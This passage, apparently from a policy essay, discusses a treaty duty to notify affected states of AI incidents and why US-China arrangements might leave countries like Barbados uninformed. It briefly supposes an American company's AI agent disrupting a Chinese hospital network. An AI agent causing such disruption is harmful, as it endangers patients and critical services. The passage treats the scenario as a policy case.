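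A duty to notify affected states would be the easiest rule to agree on, because it would not require governments to settle who pays or how companies should test their models. Governments would be more likely to adopt it if a failure killed people or an AI agent harmed a powerful country. If an American company's agent disrupted a Chinese hospital network, both governments would have an urgent reason to decide what their incident channel requires. But they might do so in a private understanding that does not entitle countries such as Barbados to notification. A smaller group, such as the Paris signatories, could sign a treaty without waiting for the United States and China, but the treaty would not oblige the American government to report on American companies.
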